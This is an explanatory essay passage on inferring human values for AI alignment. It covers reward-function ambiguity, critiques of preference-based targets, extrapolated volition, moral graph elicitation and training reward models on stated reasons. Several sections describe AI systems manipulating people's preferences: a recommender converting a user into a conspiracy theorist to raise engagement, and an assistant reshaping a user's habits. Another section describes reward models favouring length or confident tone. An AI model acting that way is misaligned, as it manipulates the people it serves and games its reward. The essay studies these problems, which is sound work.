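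Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a more general model. When a person chooses between two options, the model multiplies the difference between the options' scores by a number β. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the option with the higher score. Someone with β = 1 and scores R is exactly as likely to make any given choice as someone with β = −1 and scores −R, even though the second person tends to pick whatever she values least. Armstrong and Mindermann, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, argue that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out the second person. Nobody believes that people are like this, but the reason for rejecting this description has to come from something other than their choices.

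### Two reward functions that fit the same choice

A more realistic ambiguity arises when two sensible reasons support the same choice. Suppose Ruth, who is 75, compares imaginary treatments that each give her some months of independent life, followed by some months in which she depends on others to wash and dress her. She prefers treatment A to treatment B. One reward function, R1, is 0.5 × months of independent life. Another, R2, is −0.5 × months of dependence.

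| Treatment | Independent months | Dependent months | Score on R1 | Score on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 5 | −4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Both functions put A three points ahead of B, so both give a probability of about 95% that Ruth picks A, and her choice supports them equally. But R1 gives a 95% chance that she would pick C over D, while R2 gives about 5%. If a hospital had learned R1 when R2 was right, it would put her through eight months of what she most wanted to avoid.

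There are also many functions in between. Suppose each independent month is worth *w* to her and each dependent month costs her *v*. A is ahead of B by 6*w* + 6*v*, so any weights that add up to 0.5 fit her choice equally well. With those weights, C is ahead of D by 6*w* − 6*v*, which could be anything from 3 to −3. Asking her to choose between A and B again would not narrow this range.

Asking her once about C and D would help a lot. But it is hard to know which question to ask, because the considerations behind everyday choices often occur together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that to learn whether someone values integrity, a researcher must ask about particular conflicts, such as truth against kindness. Choosing those conflicts already requires some idea of what integrity is. Software can help choose the questions. In a user study with a robot,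 described in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people first saw three examples of good behaviour that left one consideration unsettled. The software then asked ten questions per task, adapting them to each person's earlier answers.

Knowing how much weight people give something doesn't tell us why, and their reasons matter both for predicting their choices and for respecting them. Suppose further questions establish that Ruth minds dependence very much. She may hate the idea of strangers bathing her, or she may not want Peter to give up his job to look after her. If Peter retires, only the second reason disappears. So a system that knows only the weight would mispredict her choices in a new situation, and a surrogate who knows only the weight cannot ask whether she would stand by the reason behind it.

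Reward models for chatbots have the same ambiguity. If the better of two answers is usually the longer one, people's choices could reflect a preference for length or for accuracy. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining what reward models favour, lists unnecessary length, formatting and a confident tone among the features that may raise an answer's score without making it proportionally better.

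### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal, even though better questions would give a more accurate reward function. Their first argument is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, while a preference records only that one option ranks above another. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts her health first so that she can be there for her children. A ranking of options cannot record that reason.

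They also argue that people cannot always rank their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good to her, adding £50 to one option should decide it, and it plainly wouldn't. A Bradley-Terry model must still give each country a score. If she wavers, it will give them similar scores, just as it would for someone who doesn't care which of two biscuits she gets.

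Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, is a guide to pursuing the preferences people have, but not to judging which preferences are worth having or deserve satisfaction. The woman who learned in a neglectful institution to ask for nothing could therefore meet all its requirements.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. A defender of reward functions could try to extend them to other tasks by adding reasons as features, just as R2 already includes dependence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a single score still forces every value onto one scale, and that some judgements are too complex to be simple features. Judging whether an action was helpful, for instance, requires working out what the other person was trying to do. The second point is weaker, since a large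 language model can often make such judgements. A bigger problem for the defender is that a feature's weight shows how strongly something moves a person, so Tom's craving for drink would get a very large weight whether or not he accepted it as a reason.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and when a choice is hard, it gives information without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help the user harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works somewhat like this. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge them against criteria such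 as truthfulness rather than reporting what they would like for themselves.

This is a good account of how a shared system should behave, but the system still needs to learn about individuals. An assistant has to know what Joan's values are to respect them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect assistants to learn each user's preferences separately from learning how to help. So an assistant in this role still has to work out what to infer from her choices.

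### When the system changes what people want

So far, Ruth's preferences have stayed the same while the software learned them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when preferences change, especially when the system's own actions change them. In their model, a person's state of mind can change from one step to the next, and each state of mind has its own reward function.

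Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would score the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob would give at the time, showing him five is worth −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. Whenever there are more than two steps, the best policy under this objective is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period have a similar objective.

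Judging everything by Bob's original preferences does not always solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the learning starts, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even though he would recover if the system left him alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences, which might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would later have come to question. They compare eight ways of defining success when preferences can change. Each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many situations the system should do nothing.

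Carroll and colleagues notice that the same numbers can describe good influence. The scores for Bob and the conspiracy theories would also fit a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the rest, and few people would object to that change. The scores must therefore leave out whatever makes one change acceptable and the other not. That probably includes how the change happened, such as whether anyone misled Bob, and what he would think if he knew. Christman's account of endorsement covers this sort of history, but if Bob has been thoroughly converted, he may be glad of the change even after learning how it happened.

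Even an assistant's everyday decisions can change the preferences it is trying to predict. Suppose Helen's assistant declines so many dinners that her friends stop inviting her, and she gets used to evenings at home. Its predictions would become more accurate every month because she had changed to fit them.

### What people would want if they knew more

If people's actual preferences are unreliable, a system could aim at what they would want under better conditions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a future AI far more capable than people. He describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together.

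In the simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This is very close to an endorsement test, because it discounts Fred's decision based on what he himself accepts as a reason.

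Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when Fred would want a banana only if he didn't get one. Distance, the worry about imagining Joan in a different marriage, is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible.

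Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI may prevent something if people's distant future selves would predictably regret it, but it would need much stronger evidence to steer people towards something they can't yet understand. When its extrapolation of what people would want becomes too chaotic, a young AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for people who help each other. If the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees, their decision stands, because people are too bad at such extrapolations and too fond of running other people's lives.

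"Coherent" refers to humankind as a whole. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. This differs from a simple majority vote because a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

Nobody knows how to carry out this extrapolation. Yudkowsky wrote that attempting it with ordinary programming would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that human values may not converge, and reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay obsolete almost as soon as it was published. Even for one person, the answer may depend on which improvements the AI imagines, as it did with substituted judgement.

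### The moral graph

A system can ask people about their values instead of simulating wiser versions of them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and that matter to her for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for somewhere quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects a value, and will also check that it is open, which does not.

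Their method, moral graph elicitation, works as follows:

1. A participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third asks about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what an AI system should consider in answering. If the participant replies with a slogan, it asks about the good that the slogan protects, about choices the participant has made, or about people she admires.
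3. The chatbot writes up the value as a "values card", which the participant can edit until she is satisfied.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If most of them agree, the software adds a link from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The values and links together form the moral graph.
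6. To find the leading values for a situation, the software uses PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the support for A.

In the trial, 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation took a median of 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 links. About 97% arrived at a values card, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Participants also saw their own value placed between one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise, and 89% thought the placement was fair.

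Some evidence suggests that relevant experience counted. The software identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22% of them. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

This is impressive agreement on such divisive questions, but the method may have produced some of it. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Every participant was American, and the trial did not train a model on the graph. The method could draw out what Ruth wants for herself, but participants in this trial said only what a chatbot should consider when it advises somebody else.

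### Training on stated reasons

In 2025 and 2026, other researchers added reasons directly to the training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used comparisons in which experts had picked the better of two answers and explained why. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate reasons, then had 19 language models judge the same answers and list their own reasons. Another model counted how many of the experts' reasons each list included.

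In one comparison, experts judged two sets of advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. They preferred the second set, partly because the first broke the limit and never named the product. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also picked the second set, but o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emojis and called the second set short because a heading described it that way, without checking the length. Across the whole test, the two models picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. The best models matched only about 40%.

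Wang and colleagues then trained reward models in two ways. One version was rewarded for picking the right answer, while the other received its full reward only if it also listed the experts' reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' reasons matched | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Reasons matched in creative writing, with different annotators | 24% | 17% | 25% |
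| Score of the larger model on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Training on choices alone made the model's stated reasons worse, and the share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training on reasons as well improved both the reasons and the choices, though the improvement hardly carried over to creative writing. A model that lists the experts' reasons may not be using them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model's verdicts began to contradict the reasons it gave.

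*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on people's written criticisms. The model's criticisms used 4,436 different words, compared with 1,633 for a model trained on choices alone. The larger vocabulary suggests that its criticisms were more specific, but doesn't show that they gave good reasons.

A smaller experiment gives some reason for caution. Nayak and colleagues recorded which route a person preferred in each of 350 pairs of robot routes, and why, using labels such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They compared the effect of these labels with that of a purely technical fix, a penalty that keeps the learned scores from becoming very large or changing abruptly. They tested the robot with two settings for how much the scores counted, and three people judged the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

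| Training data and method | Reached the goal safely | Judges' preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% and 65% | 33% and 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% and 68% | 65% and 67% |
| Choices and penalty | 75% and 82% | 68% and 82% |
| Choices, reasons and penalty | 78% and 73% | 67% and 80% |

Reasons clearly helped compared with choices alone. But the penalty, which contains no information about what anyone thinks, did at least as well, and adding reasons to it brought no consistent benefit. Reasons may therefore have helped partly by stabilizing learning from a small dataset, as any steadying influence would.

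All these systems learn from annotators. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a method that builds a separate reward model for each user. In the first study, 21 people watched a character pick apples on a grid of orchards and said whether it was behaving respectfully, and why. A language model then suggested which features each person seemed to be using and which others they might consider, and the person replied. The whole conversation became the instructions for a second model, which judged new scenes on that person's behalf. Nine other people did the same for a self-driving car that had to choose whom to endanger.

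The personal models agreed with their users 68% of the time on respect and 65% on the car. Models built from examples and explanations, without the reflective conversation, agreed 59% and 53% of the time. People meant very different things by "respectful". Blair and colleagues found that participants used 12 features in total, and only one pair relied on the same set. On respect, a conventional model trained on everyone's answers together did no better than guessing, at 48%. On the car, where people agreed more, conventional models given 30 answers per person did better than the personal models, at 77% to 79%.

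Part of the improvement may come from the system's influence on participants. Several changed their idea of respect because of its suggestions, and they labelled the test scenes only after the conversation. The model that took part in the conversation would then have an advantage in predicting views it had helped to form. This influence isn't necessarily bad, since people often understand their values better after a good conversation. But Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long dialogue it is hard to distinguish what users would have said for themselves from suggestions they merely accepted.

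### Costly, invented and conflicting reasons

Reasons take time to collect. The conversations in Blair and colleagues' two studies lasted 16 and 18 minutes on average, and Wang and colleagues still depend on careful human annotation. This is practical for a shared system. At 15 minutes each, the 500 participants in the moral graph trial spent about 125 hours in total, which is little for a chatbot with millions of users. A system that serves one person can save time by asking for reasons only when the answer could change its prediction. If R1 and R2 both fit Ruth's past choices and agree about the decision at hand, the system doesn't need to ask. If they disagree, one question may be enough to choose between them.

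The more serious objection is that people may invent their reasons afterwards, as they did in the choice blindness experiments. Invented reasons can even help predict choices. *RationalRewards* (2026) had a model write explanations to fit choices that people had already made between images. A reward model trained on those explanations predicted people's choices better than openly available models that output only a score. This can work even if nobody held those reasons, so better prediction does not show that a system has found a person's own reasons.

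A system can test a stated reason against new choices. If Ruth says she picked A because she dreads dependence, she should also pick D over C. If she picks C, something is wrong with her explanation or the system's understanding of it. This test works for reasons that people act on, but it would reject some that they sincerely hold. Tom says he wants to stay sober, but he drinks. His choices show that he often fails to act on this reason, but it is still his. The system should ask in such cases, as it should when a user's instructions conflict with her past choices.

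Reasons also conflict between people, and pooling their choices can hide this. Suppose that 50 people are like R1 and 50 are like R2. Nearly all of them pick A over B, but they split evenly between C and D because each half strongly favours a different one. A single Bradley-Terry model fits these results perfectly by giving each month a weight of 0.25. The model then describes someone with no preference between C and D, although all 100 people have a strong one.

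Knowing people's reasons would at least reveal the two groups, and sometimes it reduces the conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who used opposing slogans about abortion could often agree on what to pay attention to when advising the girl. The researchers left the question open in the graph in the roughly 4% of cases where no agreement emerged. For conflicts that remain, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that simple majority rule is often wrong. The people most exposed to a harm might have more say about it, or even a veto. Personal models avoid the need for a single answer when the decision affects only one person, as the choice between C and D mostly does.

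### Whose endorsement a method can claim

The endorsement test concerns one person's reasons. A group can endorse a value in a looser sense, when most members accept it as a fair basis for a system they share, even if some would not choose to live by it themselves. The methods differ in which kind of endorsement they can provide.

| Method | Whose endorsement it can claim |
|---|---|
| Scores learned from choices alone | Nobody's, because it presents no reason to accept or reject |
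| Choices with reason labels, as in Nayak and colleagues | One person's, if she picks the labels and her real reason is on the list |
| Choices with experts' reasons, as in Wang and colleagues | Only a group's, namely the experts' |
| Reflective conversation, as in Blair and colleagues | One person's |
| Extrapolated volition at a short distance | One person's, once someone has explained it and she agrees |
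| Extrapolated volition of humankind | Only a group's, and only hypothetically |
| A values card that the participant has approved | One person's |
| The finished moral graph | Only a group's |
| Standards for an assistant's role, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Only a group's, if the people affected have agreed |

Even when a person has endorsed a reason, the system may still fail to act on it. Someone can have an excellent conversation about respect and then get a model whose answers differ from hers about a third of the time. Her endorsement covers only what she said, so the system needs to check whether the reason applies to each later decision.

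Group endorsement has a different limit. Suppose a moral graph records that most people think it wiser to let one's family help than to spare them the trouble. A hospital's chatbot could reasonably raise this with Joan while she decides about dialysis. She might find it a fair question and still refuse dialysis. But if she were unconscious and the chatbot recommended dialysis on this basis, it would be replacing the reason she gave with one that most people accept.
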